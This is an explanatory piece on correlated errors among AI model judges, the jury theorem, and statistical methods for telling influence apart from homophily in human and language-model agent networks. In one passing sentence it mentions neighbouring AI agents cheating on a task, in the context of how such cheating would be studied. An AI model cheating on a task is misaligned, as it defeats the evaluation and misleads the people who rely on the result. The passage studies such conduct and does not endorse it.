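It is also unclear whether people would be more varied than the models. In a new sample of 750 replies from 15 models, 81% compared time to a river, a comparison Heraclitus also made. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to collect human answers, but abandoned it as a baseline because they suspected most submissions were AI-generated.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

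Condorcet's theorem gives the accuracy a panel should reach if its members' errors are unrelated. An odd number of voters, *n*, choose between two options, one of them correct. Each votes correctly with the same probability *p*, and the votes are independent given the correct answer. If *p* is more than ½, a majority of three or more is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its accuracy rises towards certainty as *n* grows. If *p* is less than ½, the majority is less likely to be right than a single voter, and its accuracy falls towards zero.

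Nine independent voters who are each right 68% of the time reach the correct verdict if at least five of them vote for it. The chance that exactly *j* are right is

C(9, *j*) × 0.68^*j* × 0.32^(9−*j*)

where C(9, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* voters out of nine. For *j* from five to nine, this comes to 0.192, 0.272, 0.248, 0.132 and 0.031, and the total is about 0.87. Three such voters would be right 76% of the time, and 101 of them more than 99.9% of the time.

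### Counting the votes in a panel of nine models

Kohli's nine models were right about 68% of the time on average, so they should have gained a good deal from voting. The analysis begins with an *error vector* for each model, a list of 1,000 entries with a 1 wherever the model disagreed with the majority of human annotators and a 0 everywhere else. For each of the 36 pairs of models, Kohli then calculated the correlation between the two lists. For lists of zeros and ones this is called phi, or φ. If the models' error rates are *e*₁ and *e*₂,

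φ = [P(both wrong) − *e*₁*e*₂] / √[*e*₁(1−*e*₁)*e*₂(1−*e*₂)]

Two models that each err on 32% of items would both be wrong on about 10% of them if their errors were unrelated. If their errors correlate at φ = 0.391, the average Kohli found, both would be wrong on about 19%.

The next step converts the average φ into an effective number of votes. Consider the share of the panel that is wrong on a given item. With *k* uncorrelated voters of equal accuracy, this share has a variance of σ²/*k*, where σ² is the variance of a single voter's errors. With an average correlation of φ, the variance is (σ²/*k*) × [1 + (*k*−1)φ]. The effective number of votes, *n*_eff, is the number of uncorrelated voters that would have this same variance:

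*n*_eff = *k* / [1 + (*k*−1)φ]

For the nine models, this is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 = 2.18. The result would be 9 if φ were 0 and 1 if φ were 1. Five of the models provide 1.96 effective votes on average, and adding more models with the same average correlation could never raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

An average treats all pairs as equally correlated, but the correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. Kohli therefore repeated the calculation with the largest eigenvalue of the correlation table, which measures how much of the models' variation follows a single shared pattern. The eigenvalue would be 1 if the models had no errors in common and 9 if they had identical errors. It was 4.17, and 9/4.17 gives 2.16 effective votes, almost the same as before.

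#### What independent models would have achieved

The effective number of votes does not determine how often a majority is right, because panels with the same average correlation can distribute their errors differently. Kohli simulated a panel with the same labeling tendencies as the real models but independent errors. Kohli sorted the sentence pairs into three groups by how much the human annotators disagreed, then recorded how often each model in each group chose each label when a given label was correct. For every item, the simulation drew nine votes independently from these frequencies and took the majority, repeating this 10,000 times. The simulated panel was right about 94% of the time. The real panel was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than its best member at 71.8%.

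The 94% is higher than the jury theorem's 87% mainly because these voters had three labels to choose from. A correct verdict needs five of the nine votes when there are two options, but four can be enough when there are three, because the other five votes may split three to two between the wrong labels. If nine voters with 68% accuracy divide their errors evenly between the two wrong labels, the correct label wins about 95% of the time. Kohli's figure reflects the models' actual errors, which are less evenly divided.

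Kohli's permutation test, which shuffles each model's errors within the same three difficulty groups, also rules out chance. In 10,000 shuffles, the average φ stayed close to 0.06, with a standard deviation of 0.005, and never came near the observed 0.391. The test does not identify what caused the dependence.

The result held on other tasks:

| Task | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single model | Simulated independent panel |
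|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between two sentences (MNLI) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| The same task, other sentences (SNLI) | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation (AlphaNLI) | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Choosing the better AI reply (RewardBench) | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Rewording the instructions, reversing the order of the labels or raising the temperature made almost no difference. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the effective number of votes to 1.94.

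#### Different companies, better vote counting

Mixing models from different companies helped very little. Pairs from the same company had an average φ only 0.047 higher than other pairs. The three most similar pairs each combined models from different companies, and the most similar of all was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why a lower correlation may be worth so little. Rearranging the formula for φ gives the chance that both models accept a false claim:

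P(both wrong) = *e*₁*e*₂ + φ√[*e*₁(1−*e*₁)*e*₂(1−*e*₂)]

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and the correlation between their errors (φ) is 0.36, they both accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time. Lowering φ to 0.26 reduces this only to 8.2%, whereas lowering each model's error rate to 15%, with φ still at 0.36, reduces it to 6.8%. In one test, simple classifiers read each model's judgment from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered φ from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%.

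More sophisticated ways of combining votes also did little to improve Kohli's panel. The Dawid–Skene method estimates each judge's reliability from the pattern of agreement, without knowing any correct answers. On the first task it scored 70.7%, slightly below a simple majority vote. Its standard form assumes that judges err independently once the correct answer is fixed, so it can count a shared error as evidence of reliability. Weighting the models by their measured accuracy raised the panel's score to 72.2%. Across the four tasks, these two methods closed at most 11% of the gap to the simulated panel. A method that used the correlations closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but scored below a simple majority vote on AlphaNLI.

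Sometimes a model in the group has the right answer, but it is hard to identify. For 98.4% of the Colombian law questions, at least one of 15 models had the right answer. A majority vote got 84.3% right, fewer than the best single model, which got 90.5%. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* attributes the gap to correlated errors. A vote cannot pick out the one model that is right when the others share a mistake.

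#### Are people more independent?

Panels of people did better by this measure, with 5.79 effective votes on the first task and between 4.0 and 5.8 on the three tasks for which Kohli had human annotations. But the comparison favors people. Kohli drew ten labels for each item from the pool of 100 annotators, rather than following the same annotators from item to item. One human panel therefore had ten members against the models' nine, although this makes only a small difference. More importantly, the majority of the same 100 people defined the right answer, so a mistake that most of them shared would count as correct, and any model that avoided it would be marked wrong. The figures show that models share departures from majority human opinion more than individual people do, but they cannot show how often people make the same mistake.

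#### Dependence is not herding

The model judges did not herd in the sense used here, although Kohli describes their behavior as "herding". They never communicated, so no model's answer changed because of another's. A low effective number of votes shows that errors are dependent, but not whether the cause is contact or something the members share. Nine people who all copied one another could produce a low number, but trading programs that read the same documents, or people who consult the same chatbot, could produce an equally low one without imitating one another. To detect herding, a researcher needs to know how similar the errors were before contact and how much they changed afterwards.

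### Are the models wrong, or the labels?

Disputed labels could inflate all these correlations. If the official answer to a question is wrong and nine models all give the right one, the analysis records nine simultaneous errors. Kim and colleagues had a similar problem with a third dataset, in which 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. They subtracted the human rating from each model's rating and correlated the differences between models. Any quirk in the human rating therefore becomes part of every model's "error" and makes the models look more alike.

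Kohli's data partly support the objection. Of the 51 items that all nine models got wrong, 36 came from the third of items on which annotators disagreed most. On 22 of the 51, fewer than half of the annotators had chosen the official answer, so those 22 may not all be model errors.

But the dependence remains when the disputed items are removed. Kohli repeated the calculation on the 179 items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, and found 2.67 effective votes. That is more than 2.18, so disputed labels may account for some of the correlation, but it is still far below nine. On RewardBench, where the official answers do not come from a vote of annotators, the number was even lower (1.99). Kohli also found 28 items across the three human-annotated datasets where the top two labels had tied. Switching the official answer on all of them changed the effective number of votes by at most 1.3%.

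Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some shared errors without an answer key. They gave models pairs of claims of which exactly one must be true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". A model that accepts both claims is wrong about one of them. If two models both accept both claims, they share an error that disputed labels can't explain. Suppose two models accept the same false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those pairs they also accept the true one. The check detects the shared error in those 6 pairs but misses it in the other 4, because a model that accepts only the false claim is consistent. The check therefore gives a minimum for shared error. In one comparison, it found that at least 11% of the claims two models both accepted were false, while the actual figure was as high as 37%.

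### Simultaneous discovery

Shared errors suggest that votes are not independent, because unrelated voters have little reason to make the same mistake. When two parties announce the same correct discovery, there is no shared error to provide that evidence. The sociologist Robert K. Merton called such cases "multiples", and argued in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961) that they are the normal pattern in science. He and Elinor Barber had studied 264 of them, including 179 with two discoverers and 51 with three. In Merton's view, a discovery becomes almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist, so several people are likely to make it. Much of this is common-cause agreement. For example, Darwin and Wallace each arrived at natural selection, and both credited Malthus's essay on population for the idea.

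On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP, which Leslie Valiant had conjectured in 1979. The conjecture concerns the permanent, a number calculated from a square table of numbers much like the determinant but without the minus signs. The proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. Two correct proofs of one conjecture must reach the same conclusion, so their agreement is not evidence of copying. The timing does need explaining, because two companies solved a 47-year-old problem on the same day and either may have drawn on the other's work.

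Anthropic published its proof about four hours before OpenAI, according to 张 (2026) in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, a report for China's *Science and Technology Daily*. The report describes the proofs as similar in some of their ideas but different at key steps. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains that Anthropic's proof shows that a table with *n* rows requires at least about exp((log *n*)^(4/3)) operations, ignoring constants, while OpenAI's proves a weaker bound, with 5/4 in place of 4/3. Someone who had simply reworked Anthropic's paper would have had little reason to settle for the weaker result.

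The amount of work involved also makes a last-minute copy less likely. Faisal (2026), in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*, reports that Anthropic released a 70-page paper and about 73,000 lines of computer-checkable proof. OpenAI's paper came with a formal proof too. But AI systems now write proofs so quickly that a gap of four hours is weaker evidence against copying than it would have been between two human teams. An article by miho on the Czech site Root.cz, *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*, describes the proofs as independently developed. That is plausible, but the release times and the differences between the papers do not establish it, because they can't rule out an earlier conversation or a leaked idea. They also don't show whether the ideas the proofs share came from the same published research, which both models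 had probably learned from.

One group can also influence when another announces a discovery without influencing the discovery itself. For example, a company that already had a finished proof might respond to a rival's by publishing its own within hours.

A case from July 2026 has a much clearer common cause. Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem* describes how two groups of cryptographers submitted proofs of the same result in quantum cryptography three hours apart. Seyoon Ragavan, a graduate student at MIT, wrote one, and Prabhanjan Ananth and Amit Sahai of the University of California wrote the other. Both papers credited OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra with the core ideas, according to OODA Loop's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem*. UCSB Computer Science's *An Open Quantum Encryption Problem, Solved Twice in One Day* recounts that the groups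 learned of each other through Ananth's student Yao-Ting Lin, who heard about one proof in a meeting and received a draft of the other from Ragavan the same afternoon. On this account, neither group copied the other. But since one model supplied the core ideas to both, the proofs are not independent discoveries of those ideas.

Dated records could settle much of the question of whether the VP ≠ VNP proofs were found independently. The most useful would be complete logs of the model runs that produced each proof, including the prompts, the documents the models retrieved and the first appearance of each key idea. If OpenAI's logs contained the main steps of its proof before Anthropic published, those steps could not have come from Anthropic's published paper. To rule out earlier contact, an investigator would also need to see the relevant messages between staff at the two companies and to know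 what each team had heard about the other's progress.

Testing for shared sources would require a different method, one Merton could never have used on Darwin and Wallace. A company could take an archived copy of its model from before the discovery and give it the problem again many times without web access. If the same key idea kept appearing, the model could evidently reach it without outside help while working on the problem. Training further copies without a particular paper would then show whether the idea depended on that paper, although this would be far more expensive. Models trained after 23 November would be unsuitable because their training data may include the proofs.

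## What can be inferred from observing a network

Researchers studying a group often have only a record of who is connected to whom and what each member did. They rarely have complete logs and can seldom run the group again. Connected individuals in such records usually resemble each other, but the resemblance alone doesn't show that they influence each other.

Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, explain the difficulty using the parents' question, "If your friend jumped off a bridge, would you jump too?" Suppose Joey jumps and his friend Ian jumps after him. Ian may have followed Joey's example. But the two may have become friends because they both enjoy jumping off bridges, or because they both enjoy roller coasters and the same love of thrills makes them jump. Or they may both be on a bridge that is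 about to collapse. Holding Joey back would have stopped Ian in the first case, but in the others Ian would have jumped anyway.

### The reflection problem

The economist Charles Manski named these possibilities. In *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (1991), he considers a teenager who is deciding whether to drop out of school. There is an *endogenous effect* if her decision depends on how many others in her group drop out, and a *contextual effect* if it depends on what the others are like, such as how much their families earn. In a later lecture, *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life* (2006), he contrasts endogenous effects with *correlated effects*, in which members of a group behave alike because they have similar characteristics or face similar environments, such as a town with plenty of jobs for dropouts. Only endogenous effects are social influence in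 the sense used here. Homophily and common causes produce correlated effects.

Even if there are no correlated effects, it can be impossible to separate endogenous effects from contextual ones. Bramoullé, Djebbari and Fortin (2020), in *Peer Effects in Networks*, describe the standard linear model. Let *y* be the number of years a teenager stays in school and *x* her family's income, and let *x̄* and *ȳ* be the averages of these in her group. Then

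*y* = α + γ*x* + δ*x̄* + β*ȳ* + ε

Here γ is the effect of her own family's income, δ the contextual effect and β the endogenous effect. The last term, ε, stands for everything else, and without correlated effects it averages out to zero in every group. Taking the average of both sides over the group gives

*ȳ* = α + (γ + δ)*x̄* + β*ȳ*

and therefore, as long as β is not 1,

*ȳ* = [α + (γ + δ)*x̄*] / (1 − β)

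The group's average schooling is an exact linear function of its average income. A regression can separate the effects of two quantities only if they sometimes vary independently, and these never do. Substituting the last equation into the first leaves

*y* = α/(1 − β) + γ*x* + [(δ + βγ)/(1 − β)]*x̄* + ε

The data determine only three numbers (the intercept and the coefficients of *x* and *x̄*), but the model has four unknowns. Suppose γ is 1. The model predicts *y* = 2 + *x* + *x̄* if α is 2, the contextual effect δ is 1 and there is no endogenous effect. It makes the same prediction if α is 1, the endogenous effect β is 0.5 and there is no contextual effect. Both explanations fit the data equally well, so observing more teenagers would not help the researcher choose between them.

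A nonzero coefficient on *x̄* would show that the group affects its members in some way, but only if there are no correlated effects. For example, if richer neighborhoods also have better schools, average income will predict schooling even where teenagers pay no attention to each other.

Manski named this the *reflection problem* because it resembles watching a person and their mirror image move almost together. An observer who knew nothing about optics couldn't tell, however long they watched, whether the person moves the image, the image moves the person, or something else moves both.

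A researcher also has to know which group influences each person. In another of Manski's examples, a researcher has data on students' ability, ethnicity and achievement. If she assumes that students compare themselves with others of the same ability and ethnicity, the data will fit a theory in which students match their group's average and their own ability has no direct effect. If she assumes instead that the group is everyone of the same ethnicity, and that ability and ethnicity both affect achievement directly, the same data will fit a theory in which the group has no influence.

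### A hidden trait behind the tie

Networks offer more detail than group averages, because they show who is tied to whom and often who acted first. Shalizi and Thomas prove that this is still not enough if a hidden trait affects both whom people befriend and how they behave. They use a causal diagram, in which an arrow runs from each cause to its effect. Joey's love of thrills makes him jump, and Ian's makes him jump. Both men's love of thrills also affects whether they become friends. Even if neither influences the other, the arrows form a path:

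Joey jumps ← Joey's love of thrills → friendship ← Ian's love of thrills → Ian jumps

Studies of influence compare friends. Once we know that Joey and Ian are friends, Joey's love of thrills is evidence about whether Ian loves them too, though it wouldn't be for two people picked at random. Their friendship is a common effect of both their traits, and selecting cases by a common effect creates a correlation between its causes.

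Suppose half of all people love thrills, and 50% of those who do try bungee jumping, compared with 10% of everyone else. If Ian and Joey are a random pair, Ian has a 30% chance of jumping whether or not Joey jumps. Now suppose they are friends, and that 80% of friendships are between people of the same type. Ian then has a 38% chance of jumping if Joey has jumped and a 27% chance if Joey hasn't, although neither has any effect on the other.

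Controlling for Ian's earlier behavior doesn't solve the problem, because that behavior only partly reveals his hidden trait. Assuming that all the relationships between the variables are linear doesn't solve it either. According to Shalizi and Thomas, the researcher needs to measure either everything about the trait that affects behavior or everything about it that affects friendship. She has to judge whether she has done so from her knowledge of the subject, because no statistical test of the same data can determine it.

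Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and attribute the results of copying to a shared trait. Shalizi and Thomas simulated a network with two types of people, who mostly had ties to their own type. Everyone began with one of two choices, assigned by coin toss. Then, one at a time, people picked a random neighbor and almost always copied that neighbor's choice. After 3,000 updates, one choice had become associated with one type. In one run, the association became statistically significant in one direction and later in the other. A survey at either point would have suggested that people's type determined their choice, when it had only influenced whom they copied. Similarly, if agents built on one language model mostly talk to each other, an opinion that spread among them by copying could look like a product of their training.

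### Ties that run in one direction

In a 2007 study of obesity, Nicholas Christakis and James Fowler looked for influence in friendships that only one friend had reported. If Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey doesn't name Ian, Joey presumably influences Ian more than Ian influences him. A new fast-food restaurant near both of them should make each one's weight predict the other's equally well. So if Joey's weight predicts Ian's better than Ian's predicts Joey's, that seems to be a sign of influence.

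Shalizi and Thomas produced the same asymmetry in a simulation in which no one influenced anyone else. Each of 400 people had a hidden trait between 0 and 1, and those with similar values were more likely to know each other. Each person named one acquaintance as a friend, favoring people near the middle of the range. Everyone's behavior over time depended only on the hidden trait and random noise. In about 77% of 5,000 runs, the regression coefficient for the friend a person had named was larger than the coefficient for those who had named that person. If the method were sound, this should have happened in only about half the runs.

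The asymmetry arises because the people named as friends differ from the people who name them, and because the trait affects behavior more strongly in some parts of its range than in others. A named friend's past behavior therefore gives different information about the hidden trait than a naming friend's does. Both conditions could easily hold among agents. The first would hold, for example, if many agents followed a few typical, popular accounts, since those accounts would differ systematically from their followers.

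### Friends of friends

The structure of a network can solve the reflection problem under certain conditions. Bramoullé and colleagues, who published their version in 2009, count four research teams that reached this idea independently. Suppose Ann is friends with Ben and Ben with Cara, but Ann and Cara don't know each other. The income of Cara's family may affect how long Ben stays in school, either directly or through Cara's own schooling. The method assumes that it can affect Ann only through what Ben does. If Ann's schooling still varies with the income of Cara's family after accounting for the incomes of Ann's and Ben's families, Ben's schooling must be affecting hers. Economists call a variable used this way an *instrument*.

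To state the condition for a whole network, let *G* be a table with one row for each person, which gives equal weight to each of that person's friends and zero to everyone else. Multiplying *G* by the list of incomes gives the average income of each person's friends, and multiplying by *G* again gives the average for friends of friends. In the linear model above, with friends in place of the group, the friends' expected schooling is

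constant + γ*Gx* + (δ + βγ)(*G*²*x* + β*G*³*x* + …)

The *G*²*x* term provides the separate variation that a single group lacks. Bramoullé and colleagues prove that, when everyone has at least one friend and δ + βγ is not zero, the effects can be separated if and only if *G*² is not a weighted sum of *G* and the identity matrix *I*, which stands for each person's own income. The method fails when everyone in the network is friends with everyone else, because *G*² is then such a sum. Many groups of agents have this structure, because each agent sees every other agent's answer.

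The method also assumes that researchers have already accounted for correlated effects. If ambitious Ann befriends ambitious Ben, who befriends ambitious Cara, and ambition is related to family income, then the income of Cara's family is a clue to Ann's ambition, so it will predict Ann's schooling even if Ben has no effect on her. Missing ties are also a problem, because Cara may affect Ann directly if the two are friends but neither mentioned it in the survey. In one dataset of American school students that Bramoullé and colleagues discuss, 23% appeared to have no friends, but some of them probably had friends whom the survey missed.

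Even a sound estimate of the endogenous effect would not establish its cause. Bramoullé and colleagues conclude that such regressions generally can't identify the motives behind peer effects. A teenager might stay in school to fit in, or because classes are more useful with friends there.

### Matched samples

Another approach is to compare people who were equally likely to have friends of a certain kind. Aral, Muchnik and Sundararajan (2009), in *Distinguishing influence-based contagion from homophily-driven diffusion in dynamic networks*, studied how the mobile service Yahoo! Go spread among 27.4 million users of Yahoo's instant messenger in 2007. Five months after the service launched, adopters had a five times higher percentage of adopters among their contacts than non-adopters did.

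Aral and colleagues used 46 characteristics, including location, phone type and the kinds of page a user read, to estimate each user's probability of having a friend who had adopted. They then paired each user who had such a friend with one who was about equally likely to have one but didn't, and compared adoption rates in the two groups. In the first two-week comparison, users with at least one adopter friend were about three times as likely to adopt as their matches. When the researchers chose the comparison users at random instead, the ratio was nine. They estimate that methods that ignore homophily overstated influence in this network by 300% to 700%.

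Random comparisons also made each additional adopter friend appear to have a larger effect than the one before. After matching, each additional friend had about the same effect or a smaller one. The effect had appeared to grow because larger clusters of adopters were made up of more similar people.

Among users with an adopter friend, Aral and colleagues attribute at most 49.8% of adoptions to influence. They call this an upper bound because matching removes only similarity in the traits they measured and in correlated traits. If two friends adopted because they saw the same advertisement or shared an unmeasured taste, their adoptions can still be counted as influence. Part of the 49.8% may therefore come from a hidden trait that affects both friendship and adoption, a problem that Shalizi and Thomas point out.

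*Multidimensional diffusion processes in dynamic online networks* (Easley, Patacchini and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of how much confounding can remain after matching users on observable characteristics. The study used machine learning to infer users' preferences from items they had adopted earlier, then matched users on those preferences. This reduced the estimated effect of peers significantly more than matching on observable characteristics or on the earlier adoptions themselves. However, the method may overcorrect. If friends had already influenced one another's earlier adoptions, the inferred preferences would partly reflect that influence, and matching on them would remove some of the effect the researcher wants to measure.

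### Shuffling the dates

If people copy their friends, they should tend to act after their friends do. Anagnostopoulos, Kumar and Mahdian (2008), in *Influence and Correlation in Social Networks*, based a test on this idea. They first estimate how a person's probability *p* of acting in a given period depends on the number *a* of friends who have already acted:

ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)] = *s* × ln(*a* + 1) + *c*

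A large *s* means a strong association with friends' actions. The researcher then randomly shuffles the dates among the people who acted, leaving the network unchanged, and estimates *s* again. If *s* hardly changes, the order in which people acted did not matter, so influence is unlikely to explain the association.

If each person in a chain acts only after the person before, shuffling the dates of their actions weakens the association, because only about half then act after their predecessor. Shuffling would make no difference if the people all had the same taste and acted on random dates.

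Anagnostopoulos and colleagues applied the test to 1,700 tags that Flickr users had attached to their photos. Users were more likely to start using a tag if their contacts already used it, but shuffling the dates left this association almost unchanged. Reversing the direction of the ties, much as Christakis and Fowler's argument suggests, also made almost no difference. They concluded that influence was unlikely to be the source of the association. However, they found a hint of copying in spelling mistakes. Reversing the ties made no difference for "graffiti", a small difference for "grafitti" and a slightly larger one for the rarer "graffitti".

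The test assumes that, without influence, when a person acts is unrelated to when their friends act. This may be false, because people who like to try new things early tend to know each other and will act at about the same time without any copying. In a shuffle test by Aral and colleagues, friends were 100% to 500% more likely to adopt Yahoo! Go within two days of each other than under randomly reassigned dates. But friends who adopted at about the same time also had more similar characteristics. For same-day adoptions, comparisons with random users overstated the role of influence by about 200%.

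The test can also miss influence, because it rules out effects of when friends act but not of whether they act. If a friend's recommendation leads someone to adopt, but at an unrelated later date, the order of their actions may show little sign of it. Anagnostopoulos and colleagues describe their tests as a qualitative indication of influence, not a measure of its size.

Shalizi and Thomas go further and suggest ignoring the ties. The researcher divides everyone into two random halves and checks whether one half's past behavior helps to predict the other half's future behavior, after allowing for the other half's own past. She repeats this with many random divisions and averages the results. Because she never selects pairs by friendship, she avoids the correlation between hidden traits that such selection creates. But most of the pairs she compares have no connection, so the test may have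 very little power to detect influence. It could also wrongly indicate influence if the same news reached some people before others.

### Do agents on Chirper.ai influence each other?

All the users of Chirper.ai, a social network similar to X, are language-model agents. Most have a *backstory*, a short description of their character. Each has a memory of its past activity and chooses its own actions, such as posting, searching the web, replying to others or following them. In *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, Hashemi and Macy (2026) analyzed 7 million English posts that 32,000 of these agents wrote between April 2023 and May 2024.

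Hashemi and Macy measured how similar two agents were by comparing the average embeddings of their posts. Agents were 1.22 times as similar to members of their own network community as to agents outside it, and 1.91 times as similar to agents they followed as to agents they had no connection with. Hashemi and Macy present the second figure as similarity at the time of following, and so as evidence of homophily. But their formula averages an agent's posts without a cutoff date, so it may include posts written after the tie formed. In that case, influence could have contributed to the figure.

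Hashemi and Macy looked for influence by tracking connected agents, and found that the agents' similarity to each other grew about sixfold in a year. Similarity also grew among 4,805 agents without a backstory, so the growth doesn't depend on agents having been given similar characters. The researchers consider the growth consistent with social influence.

It is, but three other processes could produce the same growth. All agents may have been drifting toward the same style, in which case pairs that never interacted would also have grown more alike. The reported curve covers only connected pairs, so it can't rule this out. Two other findings fit a general drift. Agents' posts came to resemble their backstories less over time, and posts on the platform became easier for a commercial detector to recognize as AI-written. Hashemi and Macy attribute both changes to interaction, but an agent whose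 memory fills up with its own posts might lose its character and settle into its model's usual style even if it never read anyone else's posts.

Selection among ties could also contribute. Agents can unfollow each other, so ties that last a year may be mostly between agents that were becoming more alike anyway. Average similarity across the surviving ties would then rise even if contact made no pair more similar.

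The agents may also share a hidden trait, the language model they run on. *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (2026), another study of Chirper.ai over almost the same period, notes that the platform used a pool of different models. Two agents on the same model may write alike, follow each other for that reason, and change together when the platform updates the model. Removing the backstory does not remove this effect. An update could also make a date-shuffling test falsely indicate copying, because many agents would change their behavior on the same day.

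Hashemi and Macy also trained a classifier to predict agents' political leanings. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 100, was 64.2 when it had only the backstories and 69.2 when it also had neighbors' posts and opinions. The improvement doesn't help distinguish homophily from influence, since neighbors' opinions would improve the prediction in either case.

The design therefore doesn't separate influence from homophily, and Hashemi and Macy describe their work as descriptive rather than causal. Better records would help. A platform's operator can log which model produced each post, what was in the agent's memory and which posts it had just read, whereas researchers can't measure the equivalent hidden traits in people. With such logs, a researcher could compare agents on the same model, with similar backstories and histories, that differed only in whether they had read a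 particular post. Those agents might still have come across the post for different reasons, so randomly assigned exposure is better. The same caution applies when neighboring agents both cheat on a task.

### Coordination without messages

Agents can also affect each other without exchanging messages or having observable ties. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) had groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents play a guessing game. In each round, every agent guessed a number from 0 to 50, and the ten guesses had to add up to a hidden target. The agents learned only whether the total was too high or too low. They didn't see one another's guesses or know how many others were playing.

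Ten agents that all follow the same rule will guess the same number, so their total is always a multiple of ten and can never hit a target of 205. To succeed reliably, some have to guess higher than others. But all ten receive the same feedback, and this common cause makes their guesses rise and fall together even if each agent is searching alone. Riedl wanted to know whether the groups had any coordination beyond what the shared feedback would produce.

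#### Measuring coordination

*Mutual information* measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. *Time-delayed* mutual information applies this measure to one quantity now and another later, here in the next round. *Synergy* is information that two quantities provide only in combination. If two people each toss a fair coin, you learn nothing about whether the coins match until you see both results.

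One of Riedl's measures compares the group with its members:

*S* = I(*V* now; *V* next) − the sum over all agents of I(*X* now; *V* next)

*V* is the group's error, the total of the guesses minus the target. *X* is the difference between one agent's guess and an equal share of the target. I( ; ) is mutual information. If *S* is positive, the group's current error provides more information about its next error than the sum of what each agent's contribution provides separately. A second measure tests for synergy between pairs of agents, and a third measures how well the guesses of three agents predict the group's next error.

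With so few rounds, such measures can be positive by chance, so Riedl compared each group with shuffled versions of its own data. One shuffle swaps guesses among agents within a round, which preserves the total but removes lasting roles, such as an agent that usually guesses low. The other rearranges guesses in time to break the alignment between what one agent does and what the others do next.

For one set of results, Riedl's second shuffle reordered blocks of rounds in the same way for all the agents, which kept guesses from the same round together but disrupted the sequence of the game. A real group might then differ from its shuffled version only because every agent was reacting to the last round's feedback. Riedl therefore removed linear trends from the data before shuffling. A stricter version removed the pattern that simulated agents produce when each one searches alone by repeatedly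 halving the range of possible numbers.

#### The effect of the prompt

Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three prompts. The plain prompt explained the game and recommended halving the range. Another also gave each agent a persona, with its own occupation and personality. The last added an instruction to consider what the other agents might guess and to complement them. The results depended heavily on the measure:

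| Test | Plain prompt | Personas | Personas and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with significant synergy between pairs | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Three agents' guesses predict the group's next error | No (*p* = 0.97) | No (*p* = 0.85) | Yes (*p* < 0.001) |
| Pair synergy with guesses in three bins, linear trends removed | Yes (*p* < 0.001) | Yes (*p* < 0.001) | No (*p* = 0.99) |
| Pair synergy with guesses in three bins, independent search removed | No (*p* > 0.99) | No (*p* = 0.90) | Yes (*p* = 0.025) |

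The last two rows use the same measure on the same games but give opposite results because they define the absence of coordination differently. Riedl gives more weight to the final row, since independent search is the explanation that most needs ruling out, and attributes the failure in the row above to sparse data. That is reasonable, but a single *p*-value of 0.025 among so many tests is modest evidence.

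The comparison of the whole group with its members is also weaker than it first appears. Riedl reports a highly significant result when all the groups are combined, but only about 3.5% of individual groups passed the usual 5% threshold, fewer than chance would produce. The prompts also did not significantly change how often groups found the target.

Other results do suggest that the prompts changed how the groups worked. Agents with personas differed more consistently from one another than agents with the plain prompt, and the instruction to think about others increased these differences. Groups of Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3 agents showed broadly similar patterns, but groups of the smaller Llama 3.1 8B mostly kept swinging between totals that were too high and too low.

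Coordination of this kind is not herding, since agents succeed by guessing differently. It also does not establish that any agent was responding to the others. Because Riedl assigned the prompts, differences between the conditions are good evidence of the prompts' effects. But an agent told to complement the group might pick an unusual number only because of its persona and the instruction, and would do the same if it were playing alone. An experimenter could check by giving agents recorded feedback from another group with the same target. Their guesses would then have no effect on the feedback the others received, so any remaining coordination could not have come from the agents adjusting to one another.

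## Measuring herding in markets, forecasts and polls

Markets, earnings forecasts and election polls leave detailed records, but researchers cannot rerun a past quarter or campaign with the participants kept apart. Instead, they compare the record with a *null model*, a calculation of what the record would look like if nobody had influenced anyone else. A mismatch may mean that the participants copied one another, or that the null model left out something they had in common.

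### Counting buyers and sellers

Josef Lakonishok, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny published the standard measure for fund managers in 1992. It needs only a record of which managers bought and which sold each stock in a given period, usually a quarter. For stock *i* in quarter *t*, the LSV measure, named after their initials, is

*H*(*i*,*t*) = |*p*(*i*,*t*) − *p*(*t*)| − *AF*(*i*,*t*)

Here *p*(*i*,*t*) is the share of buyers among the managers who traded the stock, and *p*(*t*) is the average of that share over all the stocks the group traded. The vertical bars remove the sign, so excess selling counts as much as excess buying. *AF* is the average gap that chance would produce if each manager independently bought with probability *p*(*t*).

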